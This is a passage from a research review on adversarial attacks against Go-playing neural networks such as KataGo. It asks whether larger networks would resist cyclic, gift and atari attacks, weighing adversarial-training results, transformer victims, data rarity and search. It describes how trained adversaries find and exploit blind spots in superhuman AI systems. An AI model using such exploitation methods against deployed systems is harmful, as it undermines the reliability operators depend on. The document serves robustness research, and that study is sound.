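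The isoperimetry assumption has attracted the most direct criticism. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop it and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their bound is of order √(n/p), without the d, so about as many parameters as examples, or a few times more, may be enough for a smooth fit. They point out that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and that 10 to 100 million parameters are enough for ImageNet. If so, the networks that Bubeck and Sellke thought too small were large enough to fit their training images robustly, though they could still fail on new ones.

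By this weaker standard, KataGo's network is 62 times too small and the language model is 18 times too small. Both shortfalls are far smaller than under the original law, but the ratio between them is the same. The original law still holds wherever the data satisfy isoperimetry, but its factor of d depends on that property, which nobody has shown Go positions or text to have.

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds however many parameters the network has. More data crowds the examples together, so a function that fits noisy labels has to become steeper. For d = 361 this has no effect, since 2.9 billion to the power 1/361 is about 1.06. If the effective dimension of Go were only 10, the bound would be about 9, and enlarging the network could not reduce it.

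The law is about how a system fits its training data, whereas an attacker cares about how it behaves on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". In *Does Order Matter* (2026), More, Das and colleagues take a step towards solving it. They consider an attacker who can move each input by up to ρ. If a smooth function has learned some of the noise, its error on its training examples stays low even after the attacker has moved them. Its error on new examples cannot be below the noise level, with or without an attacker. Learning the noise therefore creates a gap between robustness on training examples and robustness on new ones.

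More and colleagues derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. When they consider all functions of a given smoothness together, the bound has the same order as Wu and colleagues' bound, n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with small errors, which are closer to what training produces, the bound also depends on ρ. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and they note that it would enter only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. So even this work does not show that a larger network would perform better under attack.

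### Gwern's proposal to train large networks differently

The writer Gwern accepts that networks are too small, as the law seems to imply, but doubts that enlarging them in the usual way would help. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern guesses that a language model like GPT-3 might need about 100 trillion parameters to be robust. Training a model that large by the usual methods would take at least as much data as it has parameters, which is more than plausibly exists. Gwern also observes that attacks seem to weaken as parameters increase, but not necessarily if the data increases too, as one would expect from the ratio nd/p.

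The proposal is to train a huge network on a small dataset. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and would train for many passes over about 100 million words, chosen for variety and with repetition removed. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise to very high values and fall again.

Gwern's model for this is grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. If training continues for much longer, it sometimes begins to get new examples right, because it has found a general method that is simpler than memorising. The high learning rates are supposed to "catapult" the large network out of memorising and towards general solutions of this kind. Gwern expects the resulting network to be immune to adversarial attacks.

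If we count each word as one example and again set d to 361, nd is about 4 × 10¹⁰. A network of 10 trillion parameters would exceed this threshold by a factor of almost 300. This is the only case considered here that clearly satisfies the law, mainly because it uses less data. But the law is only a necessary condition, and the rest depends on whether the training method works. Gwern labels the essay's confidence "unlikely" and says there is essentially no research on training language models this large, or on using such learning rates with large ones.

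Part of the proposal counts against the size objection. Gwern suggests that even a tiny network might be robust if the unusual training led it to the right general solution, and proposes testing this with a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. If such a network resisted attack, the fragility of small networks would come from how people train them, and Go programs might not need to be larger to become robust.

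## Attacks on Go networks of different sizes and designs

Researchers have attacked Go networks of more than one design, with 1 million to 111 million parameters. Newly trained adversaries eventually beat all the strong ones. But the results are weaker evidence about size than that range suggests, because other things changed along with the number of parameters.

### Five victims and the cost of beating them

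Several members of the original team later tested defences for KataGo in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* For each defended victim, they trained a new adversary, usually by continuing to train an older one. They then divided the compute used to build the adversary, including the compute for any older adversary it started from, by the compute used to train the victim. A result of 100% would hardly count as an attack, because anyone who uses as much compute as the victim's developers did can train an equally strong player and win half the games without finding any weakness.

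The table gives win rates when the victim searches 4,096 visits per move. At that setting, all five victims play far better than any human. The last column shows only the training the team added against that victim.

| Victim | Parameters | Adversarial training | Adversary's win rate | Relative attack cost | Last stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 blocks, June 2022 | 47 million | None | 97% | 10% | 10% |
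| 60 blocks, May 2023 | 111 million | 5 months on cyclic positions | 47% | 13% | 4.5% |
| b18, December 2023 | 26 million | 1 year on cyclic positions | 65% | 13% | 3.3% |
| b18, May 2024 | 26 million | 1.4 years, with positions from two newer attacks | 75% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 40 blocks, hardened by the team | 47 million | Nine rounds of games against adversaries | 59% | 26% | 3.6% |

(An exact count gives the b18 networks 26.4 million parameters, slightly fewer than the rough formula does.)

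KataGo's developers trained the first four networks. They gradually raised the share of self-play games that start from cyclic positions from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. In February 2024 they added positions from two of the team's newer adversaries, and this worked well against those two. One of them had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network but won only 3% against the May 2024 network. The team then trained an older adversary against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days. This adversary won 75% of its games, and 56% when the network used 65,536 visits of search. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped the run to save compute.

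Those 293 GPU-days are 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. An attacker who starts from scratch needs roughly the full share of the victim's training compute, but one who already has an adversary for an earlier version of KataGo may need far less. That full share fell from 13% to 9% partly because KataGo's developers had by then used about a quarter more compute to train the victim.

The last victim in the table went through iterated adversarial training. In each round, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary, playing 18% of games against it and the rest in self-play, and then trained the adversary against the hardened network. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, whereas the attacks took 5,114. The final network also beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, so a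 network of 47 million parameters can defend against many versions of the attack at once.

The hardened KataGo still lost 59% of its games to the ninth adversary, and 42% at 65,536 visits. Hardening had increased the compute needed to attack KataGo, as the ninth adversary and its predecessors together took 3.3 times as much as the original adversary, but an attacker willing to use that much could still win often.

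Hardening also made the network a little weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits it lost 66% of its games to the version it started from, a gap of about 107 Elo points. The network may have been too small to learn its defences without losing some of its ordinary skill. But the team also switched off several of KataGo's usual self-play techniques for simplicity, and nearly a fifth of the training games were against an opponent that plays badly. Either could have weakened a network of any size.

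### Other ways to lose

All the adversaries in the table use some version of the cyclic attack. The team also found a "gift attack" that does not depend on rings. The adversary sets up a position in which the December 2023 network plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. The victim would normally capture one stone back, but here the rules forbid it because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, an adversary group that had been dead comes back to life. A human player would decline to offer the two stones. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, at a relative cost of 6%, but its success fell sharply once the victim used more than about 1,000 visits.

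The atari attack is another cyclic attack, and the team trained it against the network from the nine rounds without the intermediate versions. A stone is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move. This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari while the victim builds a long ring around some of them. Parts of the ring are connected by bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap two points long. A bamboo joint is usually secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points, its owner can play on the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint, and the victim connects it. The connecting stone fills one of the last empty points beside the ring, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

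The atari attack, at a relative cost of only 5%, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. A third adversary trained against the same network, which opens by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. A relative attack cost is therefore meaningful only for a stated amount of search. It is also an upper limit, since an undiscovered attack may have a lower cost.

Every adversary in these experiments had 6 blocks and 96 channels, or about 1 million parameters. The victims had 26 to 111 times as many. Evidently, an attacker doesn't need a larger network to beat a larger victim, at least over this range. The experiments did not test whether a larger adversary would need less training to find attacks.

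Another measure of how exploitable these networks are is how easily a person can copy the attacks. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo by hand, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy them against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits to copy the adversary trained against that network. The attack the team had developed against the May 2024 network worked on his third attempt, with the victim searching 4,096 visits. He could reproduce the gift attack only when the victim used a single visit.

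### Why the table is not a test of size

At first sight the table offers something to people who expect size to help. Of the three networks that KataGo's developers had hardened, the one with 111 million parameters lost the fewest games, although the two with 26 million had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much adversarial training. (These ratios compare the amounts of data that each network trained on after the cyclic positions went in.)

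However, the attacks on these networks were not equally thorough. Wang and colleagues stopped training the adversary for the 60-block network because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising. They roughly extrapolated that about 10,000 GPU-days of further training, instead of the 1,155 they used, might have taken it above 90%. That would be nearly 40% of the victim's training compute, so the 60-block network seems to take a lot of compute to attack. But the adversaries for the b18 networks were developed from this one and inherited what it had learned. By then the team had also noticed that victims played differently in training than in the final tests, and had made the two settings more similar.

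No two rows of the table differ only in the size of the victim network. The b18 networks also use a newer kind of block than the 60-block network, and KataGo's developers had trained them for longer.

A much better comparison would have been between KataGo's b18 and b28 networks. The b28 networks, which KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, have nearly three times as many parameters as the b18 ones and use the same kind of block. All networks in KataGo's main run also learn from the same self-play games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* left out b28 because it needed a newer version of KataGo, which the researchers would have had to merge into their own modified copy. As a result, the paper has no pair of victims that share a design but differ in size.

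Luck in the adversary's training makes small differences between victims hard to interpret. During the nine rounds, the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims at 16 visits or more. If testing had stopped there, those victims might have seemed robust, but the ninth adversary later beat all of them, even at 4,096 visits. The team thinks the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first partly successful attack they found. With only one training run against each victim, a gap like that between 47% and 65% could have a similar cause.

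### The same adversary against different sizes

Some results in the appendices of Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating size, because the adversary stays the same while the victim changes.

The original adversary trained only against networks of up to 40 blocks, but it also won all 50 games against a 60-block network searching 200 visits. That network had not yet been adversarially trained. It has more than twice as many parameters as the 40-block network, but the extra size gave no visible protection against the attack. Fifty games is a small sample, but an adversary with a true win rate below about 93% would be unlikely to win all of them.

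KataGo's developers then added the cyclic positions to its training data, and Wang and colleagues tracked how three network designs learned to resist this adversary. The networks had 26, 47 and 111 million parameters and trained on the same data. All three improved at about the same rate per training position. If KataGo failed to understand rings because it had too few parameters, one might expect the largest network to have learned faster. This is only moderate evidence against the size objection, because resisting one fixed attack is fairly easy and the networks might have differed on a harder task.

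The cyclic attack worked well against networks of 20 and 40 blocks but much less well against a 6-block network of about 1 million parameters, the first opponent in the adversary's training curriculum. A Go expert on the team who looked through the games doubted that the small network's resistance came from a better understanding of the positions. It seemed to play many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and some of these happened to save the ring. Before the adversary learned the cyclic attack, it had regularly beaten the same network by other means.

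Size appears to help against some crude attacks. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that need no training, including one that plays random legal moves and one that plays at random around the edge of the board. Without search, a 20-block network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to both. The 40-block network from 2022 did better. The most successful program, which plays around the edge, won 45% of the games in which KataGo had black. Most of the losses came from passing too early, and they nearly disappeared when the researchers added their rule about passing or when KataGo searched with as few as four visits. The larger network had also trained on more than twice as many positions, so the extra data, rather than its size, may explain why it was harder to exploit.

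Attacks tend to win less often when they are used against a different network. The adversary that won 47% of its games against the hardened 60-block network won 12.75% of 400 games against an early b18 network, also at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the original 40-block network had also fallen, from 97% to 56%. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the 20-block network and another against the 40-block one. Each did better against its own target, so the weaker 20-block network was not easier for both adversaries to beat.

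Attacks can also transfer well between networks. The ninth adversary from the iterated training, which had trained only against 40-block networks after its original curriculum, won 36% of its games against the December 2023 b18 network at 4,096 visits. But adversaries can lose so much strength in transfer that an old one's win rate badly understates what a new one could achieve. A fair comparison between sizes therefore requires training an adversary against each network.

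### A transformer that plays Go

The networks attacked so far are all convolutional, which means they process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. This design, rather than the networks' size, might make large rings of stones hard to judge. To test this, the team trained a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into patches, here two points by two, and lets every patch exchange information with every other in each layer.

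*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a transformer trained through self-play and enlarged in stages: 4 layers with 8 million parameters, then 8 layers with 15 million, and finally 16 layers with 29 million. Each larger network first trained on its predecessors' games and then played its own. Training took 563 GPU-days in total, less than 3% of what the 2022 KataGo network had received. The transformer was weaker than a convolutional network with the same computation, but with 32,768 visits it reached roughly the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

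The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer victim at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, a level at which the team estimates the transformer is superhuman. The relative attack compute is 467%, but this mostly reflects how little training the victim had, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand and found it the easiest of the new victims to attack.

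This run also gives rough evidence about the effect of size within one design. Vulnerability dropped whenever the team switched to a larger transformer, because the new network started from random weights and did not yet play well enough to fall into the trap. It rose again quickly as the network learned from the old games. The team saw no sign that vulnerability declined across a nearly fourfold increase in parameters. But the larger transformers had also trained for longer and played better, and vulnerability tended to rise with playing strength, which could have hidden a protective effect of size.

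For comparison, the team trained a small convolutional network with 3 million parameters under the same conditions. It reached the same level of vulnerability as the transformer at a lower playing strength. The team concludes that transformers may be marginally more robust at a given strength.

The team does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem, since sixteen layers may be too few for the whole-board reasoning that a large ring requires. But they doubt that a few more layers would be enough, because the transformer is also vulnerable on smaller boards, where such reasoning should be easier. The adversary beats it on a 13×13 board. On an 11×11 board, the team constructed a position with a ring in which black is winning, and the transformer, using 512 visits of search, gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the transformer's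 estimate for white fell to 1.7%, which is about right.

Another 16-layer transformer, trained on games by KataGo's stronger convolutional networks, was about 277 Elo points stronger than the original. The original was therefore not playing as well as its size allowed, and the games it learned from are a more natural explanation for its mistakes than a lack of parameters. This is some evidence against the size objection for that particular network, but it leaves open whether a transformer ten or a hundred times larger, trained on the same games, would have made the same mistakes.

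The strongest KataGo network of 2026 is also a transformer, with perhaps 78 million parameters and far more training. The earlier result shows that being a transformer is not enough to make a network safe, though it doesn't show that this one is exploitable.

### Mixing the two designs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, alternates between convolutional blocks, which are good at local patterns, and transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board. For full-size Go, they compared a network of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks with one of ten convolutional blocks. Both networks learned from the same million games between strong human amateurs on a Go server, without self-play.

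The two networks played the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions in its published games, each with a ring already on the board. Over 30 games from each position, the convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and ResTNet lost 23.91%. ResTNet lost less often in all 24 positions, but it still lost half its games from its worst position.

Ju and colleagues also had each network predict who would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for white to 1 for black. A network that is confidently wrong about every stone has an average squared error of 4, and one that answers 0 throughout has an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so its predictions were usually wrong and fairly confident. ResTNet's error was 1.07, which is a large improvement but on average no better than answering 0 throughout. The errors varied a good deal between games.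 ResTNet's was below 1 in 13 of the 24 games, and the convolutional network's was below 1 in 4 of them.

ResTNet achieved this without being larger. In the 6-block versions that Ju and colleagues built for a smaller board, the best mixed network has 6.0 million parameters and the purely convolutional one has 7.1 million, because a transformer block has fewer parameters than a convolutional block of the same width. A network's design can evidently make a good deal of difference to how it handles rings, even when its parameter count falls slightly.

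The weakness of this test is that the adversary had trained against KataGo and never against ResTNet. The vision transformer had looked almost immune to that adversary, losing 2.5% of its games, until the team trained a version of the adversary specifically to beat the transformer. The two tests are not directly comparable, because ResTNet started from positions with the trap half built, whereas the vision transformer played whole games. Still, every defended version of KataGo also did well against old adversaries before it lost to a new one, so ResTNet's 23.91% is best read as a lower limit on how often a determined attacker could win. Ju and colleagues suggest testing ResTNet with other adversarial strategies.

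### An experiment that varies only size

None of these experiments varies only size. An experiment that did would train one design at several sizes on the same positions for the same number of steps, give every size the same adversarial training or none at all, and then train a new adversary against each size. KataGo's b18 and b28 networks would be a convenient start because they share a design and a source of data, but their sizes differ by a factor of less than three. A trend would be easier to detect across a range from 5 million to 500 million parameters.

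All the adversaries would have to start training from the same point. If they started from one that could already beat a 40-block network, the networks most similar to that network would probably look the most vulnerable. Each victim would also need several adversaries, because a single training run often gets stuck. If each adversary took as much compute as the original attack, training three for each of four network sizes would take about 27,000 GPU-days, which is more than the 2022 KataGo network itself took to train. A smaller board would reduce the compute needed, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* advises against boards smaller than 13×13 because the known attacks mostly stop working on them.

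The most useful result would be a curve for each victim size, showing the adversary's win rate as its training compute increases. If the curves for larger victims had the same shape but were shifted towards higher compute, larger networks would take more compute to attack but would still be exploitable. If that shift grew only in proportion to the victims' own training compute, the defender would gain no relative advantage. The size objection would hold only if the curves for larger victims levelled off at low win rates however long the adversary trained. Even then, a researcher would have to check that the adversaries had not got stuck, as three of them did in the nine rounds.

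Comparisons between networks of different sizes also need to account for the amount of search, because a larger network uses more computation per move at the same number of visits. Testing every victim both at equal visits and at equal total computation would help separate the effect of size from the effect of the extra computation.

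## Why rare positions stay misjudged as networks grow

No experiment has varied only the size of a Go network, but knowing why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups would help predict whether a larger network would make the same mistake. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has proposed that the main cause is how rarely large rings occur in the training games. If he is right, a larger network would do better only if it learned more from the same few examples.

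### How a network could miscount a ring

In Go, the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When two groups try to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually wins. A strong network therefore needs some way to count liberties, although each of its convolutions combines information only from neighbouring points.

Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has three liberties to its east and one on its north side, the network passes a total of four to the stone's western neighbour, while other totals travel in other directions. This method counts each liberty once if the group has ends, but in a ring the totals keep going round and the same liberties are counted again and again, so the group looks much safer than it is.

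A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it miscounts, the group often survives, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can process the whole ring.

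This is a hypothesis about what the network computes, which Wu did not confirm by examining the parameters. But a simple test supports part of it. KataGo's error goes away when a misjudged position is edited so that the surrounding group no longer forms a closed ring, while the stones inside remain surrounded. The error therefore depends on the closed ring, not on the enemy stones inside it. Wu also tried ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, and all three programs badly misjudged rings.

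Rings also vary widely in size and in how many liberties and eyes (enclosed empty spaces) they have. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be in a race against a group outside it. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play explores them fairly well, and apparently too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. An adversary needs only one combination of these features that works, and it has little reason to look for others once it has found one. This would help explain why networks trained on some cyclic positions still lost to new variants of the attack.

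Wu explains the gift attack, which involves no ring, in a similar way. It relies on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier board position. This rule has several versions, and the choice between them almost never affects the best move. The shape used in the attack also appears in ordinary games, but usually the moves are played in a different order and the shape is harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in the attack positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. Wu's best guess is that the network has generalised from the many harmless cases to the one in which the rule reverses the result.

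A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain this error. The disaster is only two or three moves away, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that the network's input already marks the moves that superko forbids. KataGo Books, a set of computer analyses of small boards, describes a comparable weakness on a 7×7 board. Under Japanese rules, eyes score nothing in a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. This rule very rarely affects the result, and KataGo partly misjudges a line of play where it does.

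### Common cases first

Wu's explanation assumes that networks learn common situations before rare ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, put forward a general version of this idea. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. The k-th most used is relevant to a given example with probability

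p(k) ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them. If the network must see τ examples of a quantum to learn it, then D training examples are enough for a number proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The smaller of these two numbers sets the limit. Beyond a certain size, then, a larger network trained on the same data learns nothing more. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) merges the two limits into one smooth formula, in which the benefit of extra size depends on how much distinct data there is.

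Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial mixture of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed such a law. Larger networks solved more of the puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Their average error fell with size at a rate that implies frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.08. When the researchers grouped one small model's predictions into clusters of similar skills, the cluster sizes fell off as about 1/k^1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

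Neumann and Gros looked for the same pattern in AlphaZero. They ranked the board positions in its training games by how often they came up, and the frequency of the kth most common position fell roughly as 1/k^0.8 to 1/k. This pattern is known as Zipf's law and also appears in word frequencies. In board games it seems to come from the way play branches, since random moves produce it too.

In Connect Four, AlphaZero networks judged positions less accurately the rarer they were, even though the rare positions are mostly late in the game and much easier for a conventional solver. This was apparently because the networks had seen each rare position less often. KataGo's failure to save a ring of stones that a near-beginner might save looks similar.

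Larger networks evaluated Connect Four positions better, but in Oware and Checkers the largest ones became weaker as they lost what they had learned about openings. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an opening position changes as the program improves, which disrupts what the network has learned about it, whereas the value of an ending stays the same throughout training. In Oware, endings make up over 80% of the positions ranked about 164th or lower by frequency, so most of a large network's extra capacity goes to them, though they matter little for winning. Go doesn't have this structure, but the Oware result shows that extra capacity can go to what is common in the data rather than to what decides games.

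More recent tests on language models mostly support the idea that networks learn common things before rare ones. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. They controlled how often each task appeared, from about a thousand examples in every training batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Small models learned a little from each rare example, but training on common text erased it before the next one arrived. In a simplified mathematical version, small networks failed at rare tasks even though they could represent the solutions.

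This is good evidence for the size objection, because it shows larger networks learning rarer things from the same data. But Huang and colleagues also suggest that adding examples of a rare task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. Gains from size can also be slow. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy on rare facts by the same amount.

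What a network learns depends on more than how often it sees something. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters as they learned 91 simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but that order also reflected how the tasks were built, since a combined task usually came after its parts. In *LMEnt* (2025), models forgot some facts they had seen over a thousand times and learned others they had seen ten times or fewer.

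Some details of the quantization model are also in doubt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which fits the smooth decline in AlphaZero's accuracy better than learning them strictly one at a time.

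### A worked example

Suppose the situations in a game fall into separate kinds, and the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k². Suppose also that a network handles the K most common kinds perfectly and always fails on the rest. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the k-th kind has a frequency of about 0.61/k², and all the kinds beyond the K-th have a combined frequency of about 0.61/K.

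Raising K from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the network's failure rate in typical situations from about 0.06% to about 0.00006%, a thousandfold drop. But an opponent who can steer play needs only one kind of situation the network hasn't mastered, and infinitely many remain.

As the network grows, failures become harder to find, but how much harder depends on how the opponent searches. An opponent who samples ordinary play would have to look through about 1,600 situations on average to find a failure when the network has mastered K = 1,000 kinds of situation, and about 1.6 million when K = 1,000,000. If there are a billion kinds and the opponent can pick any of them at random, the unmastered share falls only from 99.9999% to 99.9%, so the first attempt still almost always works. A trained adversary is presumably between these extremes, because it can leave ordinary play but has to discover which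 departures are useful.

Even the opponent who samples ordinary play may gain relative to the defender. Suppose the network's size grows in proportion to K, the number of kinds of position it masters, and it needs a fixed number of examples of each kind. Mastering a thousand times as many kinds then takes a thousand times the parameters and a million times the data, so training compute rises about a billionfold. The opponent has to check a thousand times as many positions, and each takes a thousand times as much compute to evaluate. The search therefore takes a million times as much compute as before, but a thousand times less as a fraction of training compute.

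These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The exponent of 2 is convenient but makes large networks look better. With the exponent of 1.08 that Michaud and colleagues inferred for language, the same thousandfold increase in K reduces failures only from about 54% to 30%, though a failure in language may be just a slightly worse guess at the next word.

The example also assumes that K can keep growing, which requires more data as well as more parameters. If a network needs 100 examples of each kind (a number chosen only for illustration), the 4.3 billion positions that KataGo's b18 network had by May 2024 are enough for about 5,000 kinds, however large the network is. A million kinds would require about 160 trillion positions.

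Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the network has to learn each kind separately. A network that learned to count each liberty exactly once would get the count right for every kind of ring, as a human player who understands the principle does. One such general rule could remove a large part of the tail. Larger networks may be more likely to find such rules, but the frequency argument doesn't imply that they will.

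### Too few examples or too little capacity

The rival explanation is that KataGo's network lacks the capacity or depth to trace a ring of stones. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) formalizes a similar idea by extending the quantization model to include limits on what a network's design can express. If a task lies beyond those limits, more examples won't help. In their simplest forms, the two explanations make different predictions.

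| Change | If rings are too rare in the data | If the network lacks capacity or depth |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, same data | Rings stay misjudged | The network judges rings better |
| More rings in the data, same size | The network judges rings better | Rings stay misjudged, or other errors replace them |

The limited evidence from larger networks favours the data explanation. Before it trained on rings, the larger 60-block network lost every game to the original adversary. The team that found the attack also used old KataGo self-play games to train networks with wider convolutions, which carry information further in each step, and saw no improvement.

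The results of training on cyclic positions also mostly support this explanation. After several months of this training, the 60-block network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to *Early adversarial training*.

Progress was uneven, however. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu published graphs of KataGo's judgement on a set of test positions during the early months of this training. The network's choice of moves improved sooner than its estimates of who would win. In one set of positions with rings that should live, every estimate should have been above 90%, but they varied widely. Many had dipped partway through, as the network overgeneralized from rings that die. These positions are hard partly because a ring can live with "false" eyes that wouldn't save an ordinary group. Many of the curves also rose and fell together, and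 Wu says the network may have been learning a few shared concepts rather than a long list of cases.

New variants of the attack kept working, but the network hardened over nine rounds kept its old defences as it learned new ones. This suggests that the repairs didn't just move the weakness elsewhere, and it counts against the capacity explanation. The network did lose a little ordinary strength, which would fit a shortage of capacity but may have had other causes.

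A lack of depth seems an even less likely explanation. When Wu's edit opens the ring, information still has to travel about as far along the stones, but KataGo judges the position correctly. The vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, also misjudged rings on small boards.

Convolutions are not the sole cause, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely one. Both players are the same network and misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to attack one, and the games seldom expose the error. A larger network trained this way would have much the same shortage of games that expose it, even though self-play can produce as many games as its developers can afford.

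The two explanations, too few examples and too little capacity, overlap. On Wu's account, the correct way of counting takes up capacity that is more useful elsewhere while rings are so rare. A larger network might have capacity to spare for it. In the worked example, a network ten times as large can master situations a hundred times rarer, provided it has enough data. The Go record makes a shortage of examples the better explanation at the sizes tested. But the largest of those networks is only about four times the size of the smallest, whereas Huang and colleagues compared models across a thousandfold range.

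KataGo's tested networks have 26 to 111 million parameters, which places them between two of those models, at 20 million and 300 million. Training on common text interfered heavily with the rare task in the smaller model, while the larger one retained more of it. The comparison is loose because Go is much narrower than language, but a Go network with a billion parameters might learn to judge rings from the few that appear in ordinary self-play.

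## More computation per decision instead of a larger network

KataGo runs its network thousands or millions of times before each move, so it can do a lot of computation per decision even with a small network. If the program fails because it computes too little per decision, more search should fix the failure, and researchers can test that without training a larger network.

### What a search costs in tokens

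Wang and colleagues measured about 3.34 × 10¹⁰ operations for one evaluation by the 40-block network they attacked. Each visit takes roughly one evaluation, so a search of 10 million visits takes about

10⁷ × 3.34 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

A language model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. With the computation used in this one search, such a model could process about 170,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. KataGo uses that much computation on every move. A search of 4,096 visits takes only as much computation as processing about 70 tokens, or a few sentences.

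| Search per move | Model with a trillion active parameters | With 200 billion (the lower guess) | Laguna, with 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 70 tokens | 340 tokens | 8,600 tokens |
| 10 million visits | 170,000 tokens | 840,000 tokens | 21 million tokens |

These figures are approximate. KataGo stores evaluations and reuses them when the same position comes up again, which typically reduces the computation in a search by 20% to 50%. The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Neither correction changes the comparison much. KataGo still does little computation by the standards of a frontier model at 4,096 visits, but not at 10 million.

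A longer search gives KataGo more computation per decision, but no more parameters in which to store a better way of judging rings. Every evaluation passes through the same 40 blocks, and the search only averages and counts the results. Search therefore tests the objection that small networks do too little computation, but not the objection that they have too little room for knowledge.

### How attacks fare as the victim searches more

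More search helps against every attack researchers have tested this way, but by very different amounts. The table lists the win rates at different numbers of visits.

| Victim and attack | Adversary's win rate | With more search | Value of each doubling, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 blocks, 2022, original attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 40 |
| 60 blocks, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 55 |
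| b18, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| b18, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 35 |
| 40 blocks, hardened over nine rounds, ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Same network, atari attack | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 270 |
| Same network, adversary that opens by passing | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 300 |

The last column shows the average fall in the Elo gap, 400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) for a win rate w, each time the victim's visits double. For comparison, Wang and colleagues extrapolate that an older KataGo network gains about 834 Elo points in ordinary play when its visits rise from 1,600 to 80,000, or about 150 per doubling. Doubling the search therefore gains the victim between a fifth and a half as many points against the attacks in the first five rows as it does against a normal opponent.

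Some of these estimates are rough. The result at 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games. The original adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits, which is too close to its 72% at 10 million to show that the last tenfold increase helped. The search of 10 million visits also ran on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make KataGo a little weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread.

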